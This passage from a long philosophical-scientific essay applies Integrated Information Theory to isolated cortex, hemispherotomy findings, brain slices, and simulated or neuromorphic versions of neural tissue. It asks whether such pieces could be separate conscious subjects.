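A severed terminal that fires by itself is part of the unit it sits on, so its randomness is included in that unit's transition probabilities. If the terminals were quiet, a random signal generator wired to A and B could produce the same signals. But the generator would be a separate unit outside the pair, so the calculation would treat it as background.

The versions of IIT 4.0 differ on this case. Marshall and colleagues, and Albantakis and colleagues in their preprint, hold the generator fixed in its present state throughout. The generator then affects the pair as a dead terminal would, with no variation, and the φs of AB is 2. This is strange, because A and B would behave just as randomly as they do when the noise comes from their own terminals, and in that case φs is 0.

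The published equations avoid it because their cause calculation accounts for the generator's possible earlier states. A random generator's present state gives no information about its previous one, so A's present state could have come from either state of B. The loss on the cause side is zero, so φs is zero too. Under these equations, randomness has the same effect on the pair's φs wherever it comes from.

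### A piece with nothing to gain

Some fragments fail to become conscious even if the cut does no damage. Albantakis and colleagues describe a one-way ring of six units, in which each unit copies the one before it with a little noise. The whole ring is a complex with a φs of 1.74 ibits, and no smaller set of its units is integrated.

Three neighbouring units cut out of the ring form a chain in which A affects B and B affects C. C has no effect on A, so the chain's φs is zero. Any two of its units also have a φs of zero, and no unit affects itself, so the isolated chain contains no complex.

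The piece had no φs inside the ring either, so premise 1 fails here, and isolation does not create a subject. The rest of the ring has become a chain too. Cutting the ring in two reduces the number of complexes from one to zero, whereas cutting the four-unit network in two raised it from one to two.

Real cortex has many short-range connections that run in both directions, so it is not much like this ring. But it also takes part in long one-way loops, such as those that run from the cortex through the basal ganglia and the thalamus (groups of cells deep in the brain) and back. If a strip of tissue contained only part of such a loop, that part would be a chain, and any φs the strip had would have to come from its other connections.

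The chain would have had a different result under earlier versions of IIT. *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) counts a one-way chain of four elements as a complex with a value of 10 bits. Its measure added the influence in both directions across a division, so strong influence in one direction was enough.

### Playing recorded input into a fragment

An isolated column no longer receives signals from the rest of the brain. An experimenter might try to restore its former situation by recording all of those signals while the column was still in place, then playing them back with perfect timing after it was cut out. If the column had no experience of its own when it received the signals in the brain, it might seem that it would have none during the playback.

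According to IIT, the recording cannot put the column back into a larger complex. The recorder affects the column but plays the same signals whatever the column does, so the combined system has a φs of zero. The column is a complex, or contains one, as long as its own units are integrated.

The signals may be identical to those the living brain sent, but the transition table also covers states that never occurred. If a neuron in the column had fired when in fact it stayed silent, the surrounding cortex would have responded and sent back something different, while the recorder would have sent the same signals.

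Playback does not reduce the column's own integration the way random noise does, provided the recorder runs through its contents in a fixed order. The recorder's present position then determines its previous one, so what it was sending a moment ago can be calculated exactly with the published equations. In the four-unit example, playing recorded signals into the isolated pair A and B would leave the pair's φs at 2. The recording would still affect what the pair experienced, because it would drive A and B into different states.

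Tononi used much the same reasoning to explain why the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, seems to determine what people see without being part of what makes them conscious. People who lose their retinas as adults can still have vivid visual dreams. When he added or removed several pathways into a simulated main complex, the complex kept the same elements and its value changed little. The pathways delivered strong signals, but each signal affected the complex through the element that received it.

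### Tononi's simulated split brain

Surgeons have already made the kind of cut the argument describes, on a much larger scale, in split-brain patients. Tononi's 2004 paper *An information integration theory of consciousness* models the operation using a network of sixteen elements, in two groups of eight that represent the hemispheres. Two-way connections between the groups represent the corpus callosum. One further element sends signals to all the others and represents common input from below the cortex.

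Before the cut, all sixteen elements form one main complex with a value of 72 bits. A larger complex, which also includes the subcortical element, has a value of only 10 bits. When Tononi removed the connections between the groups, the main complex split into two complexes of eight elements, each with a value of 61 bits. These values can add up to more than 72 because each measures the weakest division of its own system rather than a share of a fixed total.

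The subcortical element still joined the two halves in a larger complex with a low value. Tononi connected this with the observation that some information, such as emotional arousal, seems to reach both hemispheres of a split-brain patient. In IIT 4.0, this larger complex would not exist, because the subcortical element sends signals but receives none, and any system that includes it therefore has a φs of zero. Even if φs were above zero, the exclusion postulate would rule out the overlap between the larger complex and the two halves.

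The main result depends less on the version of the theory. Each simulated hemisphere is densely connected within itself, and after the cut neither directly influences the other, so IIT 4.0 would very likely also find two complexes. The simulation supports premise 3 and the conclusion better than it supports the claim that a fragment keeps its integrated information, because Tononi gives no value for either hemisphere on its own before the cut. His model also removes the connections without disturbing how elements within each hemisphere respond to one another, so it has no silent neurons, lost background input or severed terminals firing at random.

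## Whether isolated living cortex stays integrated

The least certain premise in the argument about isolated pieces is that a fragment stays integrated after the cut. Living neurons may respond very differently after losing most of their input. A rare epilepsy operation gives some evidence of how they behave.

### A hemisphere cut off inside the skull

Hemispherotomy is a last resort for people, most of them children, whose seizures start in one damaged hemisphere and don't respond to drugs. The surgeon cuts the nerve fibres that connect this hemisphere to the other one and to the thalamus, basal ganglia and brainstem. The blood supply remains, so the tissue stays alive in the skull, but seizures can no longer spread from it. An older operation removes the hemisphere and causes more complications.

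Split-brain surgery is much less drastic than hemispherotomy, because each half of the brain keeps its sensory input, its control over muscles and its links to deep structures, including the brainstem and thalamus, which supply much of the excitation that keeps the cortex awake. After hemispherotomy, one hemisphere has lost that excitation and cannot act on the world.

The isolation may not be total. Some patients' isolated cortex still receives signals from the olfactory bulb, which handles smell. Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020), in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, add that a few connections may survive through the hypothalamus and the optic chiasm. Under IIT, these connections would probably not be enough to keep the hemisphere in a larger complex.

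A whole hemisphere should be a favourable case for the premise, because it is far larger than a slice or a column and can keep its long internal wiring. In the operation that Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) describe in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, the surgeon leaves the major fibre bundles within the hemisphere untouched. If a piece this large loses its integration, a small one probably will too, unless something replaces the missing input.

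### Sleep-like waves in awake children

Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, studied ten children who had surgery in Milan. Seven had a whole hemisphere disconnected. The other three had the temporal, parietal and occipital regions of one side disconnected, which include much of the area where IIT predicts the main complex lies. The researchers compared recordings of electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) from before the operation with recordings from 7 to 35 months after it. The children were awake for every recording, and the researchers excluded stretches with epileptic discharges.

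After surgery, slow waves of less than two cycles per second became stronger over the isolated cortex in all ten children. The spectral exponent describes how steeply EEG strength falls as frequency rises. It becomes more negative in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and in the vegetative state, in which patients show only reflexes. In all ten children, the exponent of the isolated cortex became more negative after surgery and was lower than that of the opposite hemisphere.

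Colombo and colleagues compared these values with recordings from 44 healthy children who had fallen asleep during a daytime nap. On average, the isolated cortex fell between N2 and N3, the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep, while the opposite hemisphere was closest to wakefulness. Nine of the ten isolated regions had values outside the range for awake children, and the tenth had a lower value than all but one of those children.

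The opposite hemisphere, which serves as a control, lost the same fibres between the hemispheres but kept its connections to the thalamus and brainstem, and its EEG did not slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues conclude that the slow waves come mainly from the loss of input from below the cortex. Split-brain patients keep that input, so they are a poor guide to what happens in a fully isolated piece.

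The isolated cortex differed from cortex in ordinary sleep, though. Its slow waves were smaller and lasted longer than those of N2 and N3 sleep, and it had no spindles, the brief bursts of faster activity that the thalamus generates during sleep. Without the thalamus to synchronise them, different patches of cortex may have produced slow waves at different times.

Colombo and colleagues say that their findings "provisionally support inferences of absent or reduced awareness". They have good reasons to be cautious. People woken from non-REM sleep often report some experience. In three studies that Colombo and colleagues cite, sleepers reported no experience in only 50%, 22% and 28% of awakenings, although the figure was around 70% in a recent survey of N3 sleep. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be awake and conscious while their EEG shows strong slow waves.

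The kind of slow wave may matter more than the amount. Sleep researchers distinguish large, steep waves that sweep across the cortex from small, shallow ones that arise locally, and sleepers who have mostly the local kind tend to report no experience. The waves in the isolated cortex look more like the local kind, but 19 scalp electrodes are too few to confirm this. Scalp electrodes can also miss small regions with wake-like activity, which recordings from inside the brain have shown in people with sleep disorders.

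The tissue was also abnormal before surgery. Six of the children had brain damage from around the time of birth, four had malformed cortex, and activity on the diseased side was already slightly slow. The large change after surgery is therefore stronger evidence than the final values alone.

### Why slow waves suggest a low φs

Tononi and Boly use slow waves to explain why people can lose consciousness in deep sleep while their cortex remains active. The brainstem then releases less of the chemicals that keep neurons ready to respond, and the neurons become bistable, alternating between firing and silence. Any burst of activity soon leads to an OFF-period, a silence that lasts tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Because most inputs lead to the same silence, one can infer little about the signals a neuron has just received from what it does next.

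The pair of units that copy each other shows how this affects φs. Suppose that both are off, and that each would come on if its partner did, except that it sometimes falls silent instead. The equations of IIT 4.0 then give these values:

| How often a unit falls silent when it should come on | φs of the pair, in ibits |
|---|---|
| Never | 2 |
| Half the time | 0.37 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.04 |
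| Always | 0 |

The two units in this example lose their integration because their different states now lead to the same next state. The connections between them are uncut, and no severed terminals are firing at random. Silence alone doesn't explain the loss, since an inactive neuron can still contribute to experience.

*Bistability breaks-off deterministic responses to intracortical stimulation during non-REM sleep* (Pigorini et al., 2015) reports something similar in people with epilepsy who had electrodes inside their brains. When patients were awake, a pulse to the cortex set off a chain of responses with consistent timing. During non-REM sleep, the same pulse caused a slow wave and an OFF-period. Activity then returned to levels like those of wakefulness, but its timing no longer depended on the pulse.

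If neighbouring neurons can still affect one another reliably but distant areas cannot, the search for complexes should find many small ones and no large one, as it did in the network of three weakly linked pairs. A hemisphere full of slow waves might then contain only tiny complexes, which Tononi and Boly call "ontological dust".

Nobody has measured φs in a brain, so this conclusion rests on a chain of inferences. Colombo and colleagues recorded slow waves at the scalp in the hemispherotomy patients. Intracranial recordings in other people link such waves to OFF-periods, and stimulation experiments during sleep link OFF-periods to a loss of lasting effects. The last step, from lost effects to a low φs, comes from the theory. Each step is plausible, but the waves in isolated hemispheres differ from those in sleeping ones in size, length and probably synchrony, so the values for sleep may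 not carry over exactly.

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is a more direct test. It measures how the cortex responds to a magnetic pulse through the skull. A response that spreads widely and differs from place to place is hard to compress and scores high, while one that is local or the same everywhere compresses well and scores low. PCI is high in people who are awake or dreaming and low in dreamless sleep and anaesthesia. Tononi and Boly call it only a "crude proxy" for the capacity for integrated information, but it at least measures effects, whereas an ordinary EEG records activity. Colombo and colleagues recommend using it on isolated hemispheres, though Bayne, Seth and Massimini point out that stimulating cortex prone to epilepsy carries risks.

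### Networks that survive the operation

Functional MRI results are somewhat different, with several networks persisting in an isolated hemisphere. The scans measure neural activity indirectly, by tracking changes in blood oxygen, and a network is a set of regions whose signals rise and fall together.

Blauwblomme and colleagues scanned two boys, aged 17 and 4, without sedation about three years after hemispherotomy. The signals of their two hemispheres were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.09 and 0.03, against medians of 0.50 and 0.75 in healthy children of similar ages. Blood flow in the isolated hemisphere was about 37% of normal in the older boy and 76% in the younger. Yet the researchers still found all six networks they looked for in that hemisphere, including those for vision, hearing and movement.

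They then tried to estimate how conscious each of the older boy's hemispheres was, using a classifier they had trained on scans of 45 brain-damaged adults. Of these, 26 were in a minimally conscious state, meaning they showed some complex responses such as following a moving object, and 19 were in a vegetative state. The classifier gave the healthy hemisphere a 0.96 probability of belonging with the minimally conscious patients and the isolated one 0.65.

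The "lower level of consciousness" in the paper's title is based on these numbers, which are weak evidence. They come from one patient and two measurements per hemisphere. The classifier had no category for a normal waking brain, so the highest category it could assign to either hemisphere of this patient, a trilingual student, was "minimally conscious". A probability of 0.65 also favours the minimally conscious group over the vegetative one. Blauwblomme and colleagues treat the result as only indicative, partly because the minimally conscious state is defined by behaviour, which does not establish what the patient experiences.

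Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, studied the default-mode network in a larger group of 26 patients and 24 healthy controls. This set of regions becomes more active when people remember, plan or daydream, so it is an obvious place to look for experience that does not depend on the senses. They could analyze the isolated side in only eight patients, because in the others the original damage covered too much of the network.

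The researchers chose a point near the back of the network and looked for regions whose signals correlated with the signal there. In the eight isolated hemispheres, as in the controls, the signal at this point rose and fell with that of the medial prefrontal cortex at the front. These positive correlations did not differ significantly between the two groups, although a difference could easily go undetected in a sample of eight. The negative correlations, in which other regions become less active as the network becomes more active, were significantly weaker in the isolated hemispheres than in the controls.

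Two patients also had scans from before surgery. Each had one default-mode network across both hemispheres before the operation and two separate ones afterwards, though in one patient the isolated network had lost its front part by five months.

Bauer and colleagues conclude that the isolated hemisphere meets a necessary condition for consciousness, but say this does not show it is conscious. They add that if it is conscious, the loss of negative correlations suggests a lower level of consciousness than in normal wakefulness. Meeting the condition also does little to distinguish conscious brains from unconscious ones, since Colombo and colleagues cite studies in which the default-mode network persisted in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in coma.

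The scan and EEG results can both be correct because they concern different timescales. Bauer and colleagues analysed fluctuations that take between about 12 seconds and two minutes, while a slow wave takes about a second. Two regions can become more and less active together over a minute even if the neurons in both stop firing about once a second.

Correlation also differs from the causal power that φs measures, since two regions may follow a common source without affecting each other. In an isolated hemisphere, the thalamus can't be that source, so it's more likely that the cortex's own fibres produce the correlations. But the hemispheres still share blood vessels. In the younger boy, Blauwblomme and colleagues found an apparent link between the isolated cortex and the cerebellum that should have been impossible after the operation, and it vanished once they removed the signal from a large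 vein. On balance, the scans support the claim that the wiring survives. The EEG bears more directly on whether the wiring still carries differences from one region to another, and it suggests that much of this ability has been lost.

### Islands of awareness

Bayne, Seth and Massimini use the term "island of awareness" for a stream of consciousness that sensory input does not shape and that cannot be expressed through movement. Besides isolated hemispheres, they consider cerebral organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, and brains kept alive outside the body. All three also worked on the 2025 EEG study, in which they tried to answer the question from their earlier paper in the case of hemispherotomy.

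Consciousness can continue with very little contact with the world. People dream, and some patients under the anaesthetic ketamine have vivid and frightening experiences during surgery. Patients with severe Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves, may lose all movement and much of their sensation, and some later recall being vividly conscious throughout.

We know about these experiences because the people later regain the ability to speak, which an isolated hemisphere never does. The patient can answer questions, but the answers come from the other hemisphere, which has no access to anything the isolated one might experience. So when a child says that nothing feels strange after the operation, this isn't evidence for or against experience in the isolated hemisphere.

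Researchers trust PCI and the spectral exponent because their values match what people report, sometimes after waking up. Applying these measures to a hemisphere that can never report means assuming that the match still holds. This assumption is more reasonable for an isolated hemisphere than for an organoid, because the hemisphere developed as part of a human brain. In patients whose isolated cortex still receives smell signals, Colombo and colleagues suggest testing whether it responds differently to familiar and unfamiliar odours. This would show what the tissue can process, though it might process odours without experiencing them.

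Whether such islands are possible depends on the theory of consciousness. They are impossible if experience requires continuing interaction with a body and an environment. In global workspace theory, a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so an island would need frontal and parietal circuits that can still support the broadcast. IIT allows islands in principle, and Bayne, Seth and Massimini take it to predict that an island's degree of consciousness would vary with its cause-effect power.

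Researchers also disagree about the role of the structures below the cortex. These structures may only keep the cortex in a state in which it can be conscious, in which case something else could in principle take over that role. Or they may be part of what is conscious, in which case isolated cortex could not be conscious however active it was. IIT takes the first view, at least of the arousal systems in the brainstem, which Tononi and Boly class as background conditions.

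### Taking slices out of the slow-wave state

If the first view is right, the slow waves need not be a permanent result of isolation. In the Milan patients, they were still present up to three years later, so the cortex does not seem to recover unaided. But nobody had tried to replace what the brainstem used to supply, as physiologists have done in brain slices.

D'Andola, Rebollo and colleagues (2017), in *Bistability, Causality, and Complexity in Cortical Networks*, adapted PCI to slices by stimulating the tissue with an electrode and measuring the complexity of its response. Drugs that made the neurons less bistable raised the complexity, while drugs that only made them more excitable had a smaller effect. This fits the IIT account, in which slow waves are a problem because different inputs lead to the same silence, not because there is too little activity.

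Barbero-Castillo, Mateos-Aparicio and colleagues (2021) extended the method in *Impact of GABAA and GABAB Inhibition on Cortical Dynamics and Perturbational Complexity*. They cut slices 0.4 millimetres thick from the visual cortex of ferrets and kept them in a fluid in which slow waves arise spontaneously. They then added noradrenaline and carbachol, a drug that imitates acetylcholine. The brainstem normally releases both noradrenaline and acetylcholine into the cortex. The slow waves stopped, but the neurons still fired together about twice a second. To get the irregular activity typical of waking cortex, the researchers also had to cool the slices from 34 to 32°C and lower the calcium in the fluid.

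Responses to stimulation were more complex in this wake-like state than in the slow-wave state. When the researchers gradually blocked one of the main kinds of inhibition between neurons, the activity became synchronised again and the complexity fell.

A slice in a dish can therefore leave the slow-wave state without any connection to a brainstem. This doesn't show that the slice becomes conscious, or even that it becomes a single complex. The slice version of PCI uses different electrodes and a different kind of stimulation from the human version, so its scores can't be compared directly with those of awake and sleeping people. The slices had also been isolated for only hours, and cortex isolated for years may have changed in ways the same drugs would not undo.

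Size may also limit how integrated an isolated piece of cortex stays. Bayne, Seth and Massimini describe recordings from slabs of cortex isolated by cutting the fibres beneath them. Slabs of 30 by 20 millimetres produced slow waves about once a second. Slabs of 10 by 6 millimetres were mostly silent, with activity only every 10 to 30 seconds, because they had fewer excitatory connections between neurons. A column half a millimetre wide would have fewer still. Without drugs or other added input, an isolated living column may show very little activity, and its φs would depend on whether its quiet neurons could still respond to one another.

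### Excitability in a model

A simulated fragment has no brainstem to be disconnected from, so it enters the slow-wave state only if its builders give it properties that produce slow waves, and they may have good reasons not to.

Barbero-Castillo and colleagues also built a computer model of their slices, with 2,500 neurons on a square grid. Each excitatory neuron connects to half of the neurons in the 7-by-7 square around it, and each inhibitory neuron to 90% of those in a 5-by-5 square. With one set of parameters, the model produces slow waves. To make it behave like waking cortex, the researchers switched off one potassium current, which normally lets charge leak out of the neurons and makes them harder to excite. Noradrenaline and acetylcholine reduce the same current in living cells. To produce wake-like activity in the real slices, the researchers used two drugs, a lower temperature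 and less calcium.

The evidence from hemispherotomy therefore applies only to models that reproduce the loss of input from below the cortex. Someone who simulates a column to study how an awake animal sees will adjust its excitability and background input until it responds as it would in that animal. If IIT applies to simulated neurons at all, which depends on the hardware, this adjustment removes the main reason for thinking that the isolated piece has lost its integration. The model's dense grid of local, two-way connections also favours a high φs.

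However, wake-like activity doesn't guarantee a high φs. Every neuron in the model receives random excitatory signals from outside the network, at a rate of 500 a second. Such input can keep neurons close to firing, but under the published equations of IIT 4.0 random input can also lower φs, as it did in the four-unit network. The balance between excitation and inhibition also matters. In both the slices and the model, responses were most complex at normal levels of inhibition, and in the model their complexity fell when inhibition was either weaker or stronger. Two simulations of the same column with identical wiring could therefore differ greatly in integration.

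## Whether a simulated slice counts as an isolated slice

The argument about isolated pieces concerns neurons, or switches standing in for neurons, that physically act on one another. A slice simulated on an ordinary computer consists instead of stored numbers and the circuits that change them, and IIT calculates φs for the circuits. The modelled slice is therefore not a candidate system, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

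Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, give two examples of what IIT now calls units: a neuron in a brain and a logic gate in a computer (a small circuit that turns one or more on-off inputs into an on-off output). They conclude that a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain "would experience next to nothing". In their view, a computer that simulates a brain does not have the brain's experience, just as a computer that simulates a giant star does not bend space-time around itself. The computer is as real as the brain, but IIT has to assess it by its own physical causes and effects.

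This comparison illustrates the position more than it supports it. A simulated star has no gravity, but a simulated calculator does add, so we would first need to know whether experience is more like gravity or addition. IIT's better argument is that φs can differ when different hardware does the same job.

### Three ways to count to eight

Albantakis and colleagues compare three systems that count to eight. Each has three on-off units, which together have eight possible states, one for each step of the count. The systems produce the same outputs from the same inputs, but their units interact differently. The first two systems are each a single complex, with a Φ of about 21 ibits for the first and about 3.6 for the second. The third has a φs of zero and splits in two. According to IIT, the first two systems therefore differ greatly in how much they experience, and the third is not one subject.

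A fourth design, an ordinary binary counter, counts without being integrated. Its first unit switches at every count. The second switches only if the first was on, and the third only if the first two were both on. The first unit affects the other two, but neither affects the first. A partition that cuts only the influence of the other two on the first therefore changes nothing, so the counter's φs is zero.

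Much more complicated behaviour doesn't require integration either. As Albantakis and colleagues note, a feed-forward system, in which signals only travel forward, can reproduce the input-output behaviour of any system with loops, as long as its states are discrete. To imitate the pair of units that copy each other, for example, an engineer could build a new pair for every time step and let each pair set the state of the next. The outputs would match for as many steps as there were pairs, but no later pair would affect an earlier one, so φs would be zero. Critics of IIT have used such constructions to argue that nobody could test the theory.

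A simulated slice could therefore match the activity of real tissue without having its φs. But a feed-forward circuit is an extreme case, and a computer is not feed-forward. It contains many loops, because its processor reads from memory and writes back to it.

### A small computer simulating an integrated network

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, including Tononi and Koch, applied IIT directly to a computer in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024). They analysed pairs of systems made of simple on-off units. In each pair, a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory, simulated the other system.

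Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, summarise one such pair. The target, PQRS, is a deterministic system of four units with feedback among them, and its Φ is 391.25 ibits. The computer has 117 units and produces the same outputs, but its Φ is less than 6 ibits.

Simulating something even simpler, the pair of units that copy each other, shows part of the reason. Two physical switches wired directly to each other have a φs of 2 ibits as a pair. In the computer, two memory cells hold the states of the modelled units, and the processor reads each cell and writes its value into the other. Most of the time, each cell keeps its own state, like the pair of units that each copy themselves, which has a φs of zero. When the processor writes to a cell, the new value comes from the processor, not directly from the other cell. The φs of the two cells is therefore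 zero at every moment, even though they go through the same sequence of states as the switches.

Any influence the two cells have on each other through the processor doesn't count towards φs, because it runs through the background, just as loops through the rest of the brain never counted towards a column's. To count that influence, we would have to add the processor to the candidate, and then we would no longer be calculating the φs of the modelled pair.

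Adding the processor doesn't help much either. Suppose a candidate includes the processor and a memory cell that the processor isn't currently reading. One possible partition replaces the cell's outputs with noise. Nothing is reading those outputs, so the probabilities for the next state of everything else stay the same, and the loss on the effect side is zero. One unread cell therefore gives the whole candidate a φs of zero. A silent neuron doesn't usually have this effect, because its synapses stay connected.

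This reasoning applies the equations of IIT 4.0 to idealised circuits over one tick of the computer's clock. The processor reads more cells over a longer time step, and a complete analysis would have to compare descriptions at longer steps too. But the result agrees with what Tononi's group expects of computers in general. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a physical computer would probably break down into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, regardless of its software.

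### How far the result reaches

Findlay and colleagues claim that their conclusion does not depend on what the simulated system does. That is plausible, since a new program changes what the memory cells contain but not how they connect to the processor. They are more cautious about brains, writing that a digital computer could simulate human behaviour without replicating human experience, "possibly even" by simulating the neurons. Tononi and Boly are less cautious and say that IIT's postulates can already prove that present-day computers would not share our experience even if they did everything we do.

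"Prove" seems too strong for a real machine. A modern processor has billions of transistors, far too many for anyone to calculate its φs. Large simulations also run on many processors, so no single processor is the bottleneck it would be in a basic computer. But each processor usually keeps many modelled neurons in memory and works on a few at a time, so the argument about unread cells still applies. A proper calculation seems unlikely to find a complex whose units match the modelled neurons.

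Chandaria and colleagues point out that the small computer produces the same outputs as PQRS by a different algorithm, so the two differ in more than hardware. The comparison is strong evidence that, under IIT, equal behaviour does not imply equal experience. It is weaker evidence about a simulation that follows its target's internal workings step by step, as a simulated slice usually does. For such a simulation, the argument depends on the general points about memory and shared processors.

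### A slice and a whole brain on the same machine

Suppose a laboratory simulates a slice on a conventional computer and later simulates a whole brain on the same computer. The circuits and their connections are the same both times. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), IIT implies that a conventional computer is not conscious whatever program it runs, even a perfect simulation of a human brain. If so, neither simulation produces a complex made of modelled neurons.

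The simulated slice then has no experience, but for a different reason than a slice inside a living brain, which a more integrated system excludes. No such system exists on the computer, and adding the rest of the brain to the model would not create one. Exclusion therefore gives no reason to prefer simulating either the slice or the whole brain.

The computer may still contain tiny complexes among its circuits, which is presumably why Tononi and Koch write "next to nothing" rather than "nothing". Simulating a whole brain would probably take more machines than simulating a slice, and so involve more of these complexes. But the increase would come from the extra machines, as it would for a large weather forecast, and not from the modelled tissue being complete.

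A living slice could also be connected to a simulated brain. Unlike a recording, the simulation would respond to what the slice did, so signals would run in a loop and the combined system would not automatically have a φs of zero. But any larger system that included much of the computer would probably have a very low φs, because computer circuits contain unread memory cells and shared processors. Under IIT, the slice could therefore be a complex even if it received exactly the signals that a brain would have sent, because the simulation would restore its normal activity but not the larger system that used to exclude it.

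### Chips with a circuit for each neuron

IIT allows for consciousness in systems that are not made of living cells. According to *What we are is more than what we do*, a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are. *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of IIT, reports that Tononi and Koch accept consciousness in neuromorphic hardware with the brain's connectivity and dynamics. Neuromorphic chips use physical circuits to represent neurons and synapses. If those circuits interact directly, a slice built on such a chip could be a candidate system, and the argument about isolated pieces could apply to it.

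Engineers use the label "neuromorphic" for quite different designs, so the label alone doesn't answer the question. Intel's Loihi 2, a research chip from 2021, can model up to a million neurons but has only 128 neural cores, so one core has to handle thousands of neurons. It keeps their states in memory and updates them in turn. At the level of single neurons, such a core resembles a small conventional computer more than a piece of cortex, and the unread memory cells are a problem for its φs too. Other designs give each neuron its own analogue circuit, which removes this particular problem.

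The connections between the circuits also have to form physical loops, and it matters what those loops pass through. If circuit A affects circuit B only through one relay, and B affects A only through another, the four parts form a one-way ring, which can be a complex, as the six-unit ring was. But A and B without the relays have a φs of zero, so the two-neuron network that the designer intended is not a complex.

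A relay that serves only one neuron might count as part of that neuron, much as an axon does, but a router that carries messages for all the neurons cannot be part of each of them. Loihi 2 sends messages between cores over a shared network, so any large complex on the chip would probably have to include parts of that network. The complex's cause-effect structure would then differ from that of the modelled tissue.

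A clock that sends signals to every circuit and receives none cannot belong to a complex with them, but its timing can still change their φs. Suppose two units copy each other on every second tick and keep their own states on the ticks between. Just before they copy, each affects the other's next state but did not affect the other's present one. Just after they copy, each has affected the other's present state but does not affect the other's next one. Because φs is the smaller of the losses on the cause and effect sides, the published equations give the pair a φs of zero on every tick.

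Over a step of two ticks, however, the units do copy each other reliably. If this longer step is the grain with the highest φs, the pair may regain its 2 ibits under IIT. A clock that only paces directly interacting circuits therefore matters less than one that also organises turns on a shared circuit. Loihi 2 has no chip-wide clock, but its cores signal to one another so that they all begin each modelled time step together.

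Even if a chip passed these checks, the question of grain would remain. Under IIT, there might be more integration among the transistors inside a neuron circuit than in the circuit as a whole, in which case the circuit could not serve as one unit. If the circuits did work as units, the earlier reasoning would apply with little change. A column on the chip could be part of a larger complex while the rest of the modelled brain was running, and become a complex of its own once somebody disabled the links between them.

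*Neuromorphic Correlates of Artificial Consciousness* (2024) goes further and proposes training networks of artificial spiking neurons to reach a high Φ. This is speculative, and according to the paper, current technology is far from simulating the complete circuitry. The proposal would fit IIT only if somebody calculated Φ for the chip itself. If the spiking network ran on an ordinary computer, a high Φ for the simulated network would not be evidence that the computer itself has a high Φ.

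### Calculating φs on the modelled network

Someone could instead hold that the simulated network is what matters. Computational functionalism holds that performing the right kind of computation is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, whatever the hardware is made of. A person drawn to both this view and IIT might apply IIT's mathematics to the causal pattern that a program realises. The units would then be the modelled neurons, and the transition table would come from the equations that update them.

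Under this hybrid reading, the argument about isolated pieces applies again. A program could simulate the four-unit network in which every pair has a φs of 2 and the whole has a φs of 4. If somebody deleted units C and D and fixed the missing inputs at "off", the modelled pair AB would keep its φs of 2, and no larger system would exclude it. The argument's conditions would be easier to meet in software than in tissue, because the programmer decides what happens at the severed inputs.

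Kanai and Ma (2026) give the best defence of something close to this view in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They agree with IIT that consciousness must depend on the system itself and not on how an observer labels it. But they argue that starting by classifying a machine as a digital computer and taking its hardware elements as the units, as IIT does, violates this requirement, because the choice of units comes from outside the system. A combination of hardware elements might capture the machine's own organisation better than the individual elements, and in principle one could apply IIT to such combinations.

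Kanai and Ma count a description only if its states make a physical difference, change in regular ways when somebody intervenes on them, and, together with the inputs, determine what comes next. A code that maps the states of a rock onto those of a brain fails this test because altering the rock would not have the effects that the code predicts.

Their worked example has two variables, x and y. At each step, x takes the value of y, while y takes the value of x, flipped if an input is on. With the input off, this is the pair of units that copy each other. They compare four machines that can produce the same outputs, at least for a chosen input or a limited time:

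| Machine | Does it realise the two-variable system, according to Kanai and Ma? |
|---|---|
| Two registers that the machine overwrites at every step | Yes, because changing a register has the same later effects as changing x or y |
| A feed-forward circuit with new parts for every step | No, because no single part plays the role of y over time |
| A table that lists the output for every input history | No, because it has no x or y to change |
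| A player that replays one recorded run | No, because it would not respond to a different input |

The feed-forward circuit and the recording would also fail under IIT, and the table almost certainly would too. The first machine would qualify if its registers were switches wired to each other. Kanai and Ma disagree with IIT about registers that are ordinary memory cells, with a processor carrying the influence between them. They allow such registers, provided that the physical machine supports the right responses to interventions. They call it an open scientific question whether present-day computers meet their conditions for anything like a brain.

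Suppose we replace a brain's neurons one at a time with tiny chips that respond in the same way and keep the same connections. Kanai and Ma cite the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that it would be hard to explain how experience could change during such a replacement if nothing in the system was sensitive to the change. This is compatible with IIT if the chips preserve the causal structure. Now suppose we merge the chips in pairs until one processor does the work of all of them in turn. The brain's behaviour stays the same throughout, but IIT implies that its consciousness disappears at some point. Functionalists find this strange, while IIT's defenders think it should happen, because a system with causal power over itself has been replaced by one that only produces the same sequence of states.

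IIT can also reply that a group of elements counts as a unit only if it is more integrated than any system made from its own parts. The memory cells that store a modelled neuron's voltage usually sit next to one another without interacting, so they don't qualify. Kanai and Ma offer a looser test for what belongs to the system itself, but they do not settle which combinations of hardware elements would count as its real units. IIT's rule does give a definite answer, but only someone who already accepts the rule has to accept that answer.

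The second reply appeals to exclusion. If circuits in the machine already belong to small complexes, a modelled slice that used the same circuits would be another subject overlapping them. IIT rules out such overlap and holds that a system is conscious only at the grain with the highest φs. Kanai and Ma don't assume this rule and allow that a system might be conscious at several grains at once. They claim only that the possibility of a conscious simulation depends on whether exclusion is right.

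If the hybrid keeps exclusion in full, the modelled slice has to compete with the circuits that run it, and IIT's verdict on computers applies again. If it drops exclusion, any modelled column with a positive φs already has an experience while it is part of a larger simulation, so isolating it creates nothing new. Isolating a slice gives it an experience only if exclusion applies among overlapping sets of modelled neurons but not between the model and its hardware. Someone could adopt that rule, but it needs its own defence, because the usual worry about counting the same physical influence twice would seem to apply to a program and its circuits just as it does to a column and a brain.

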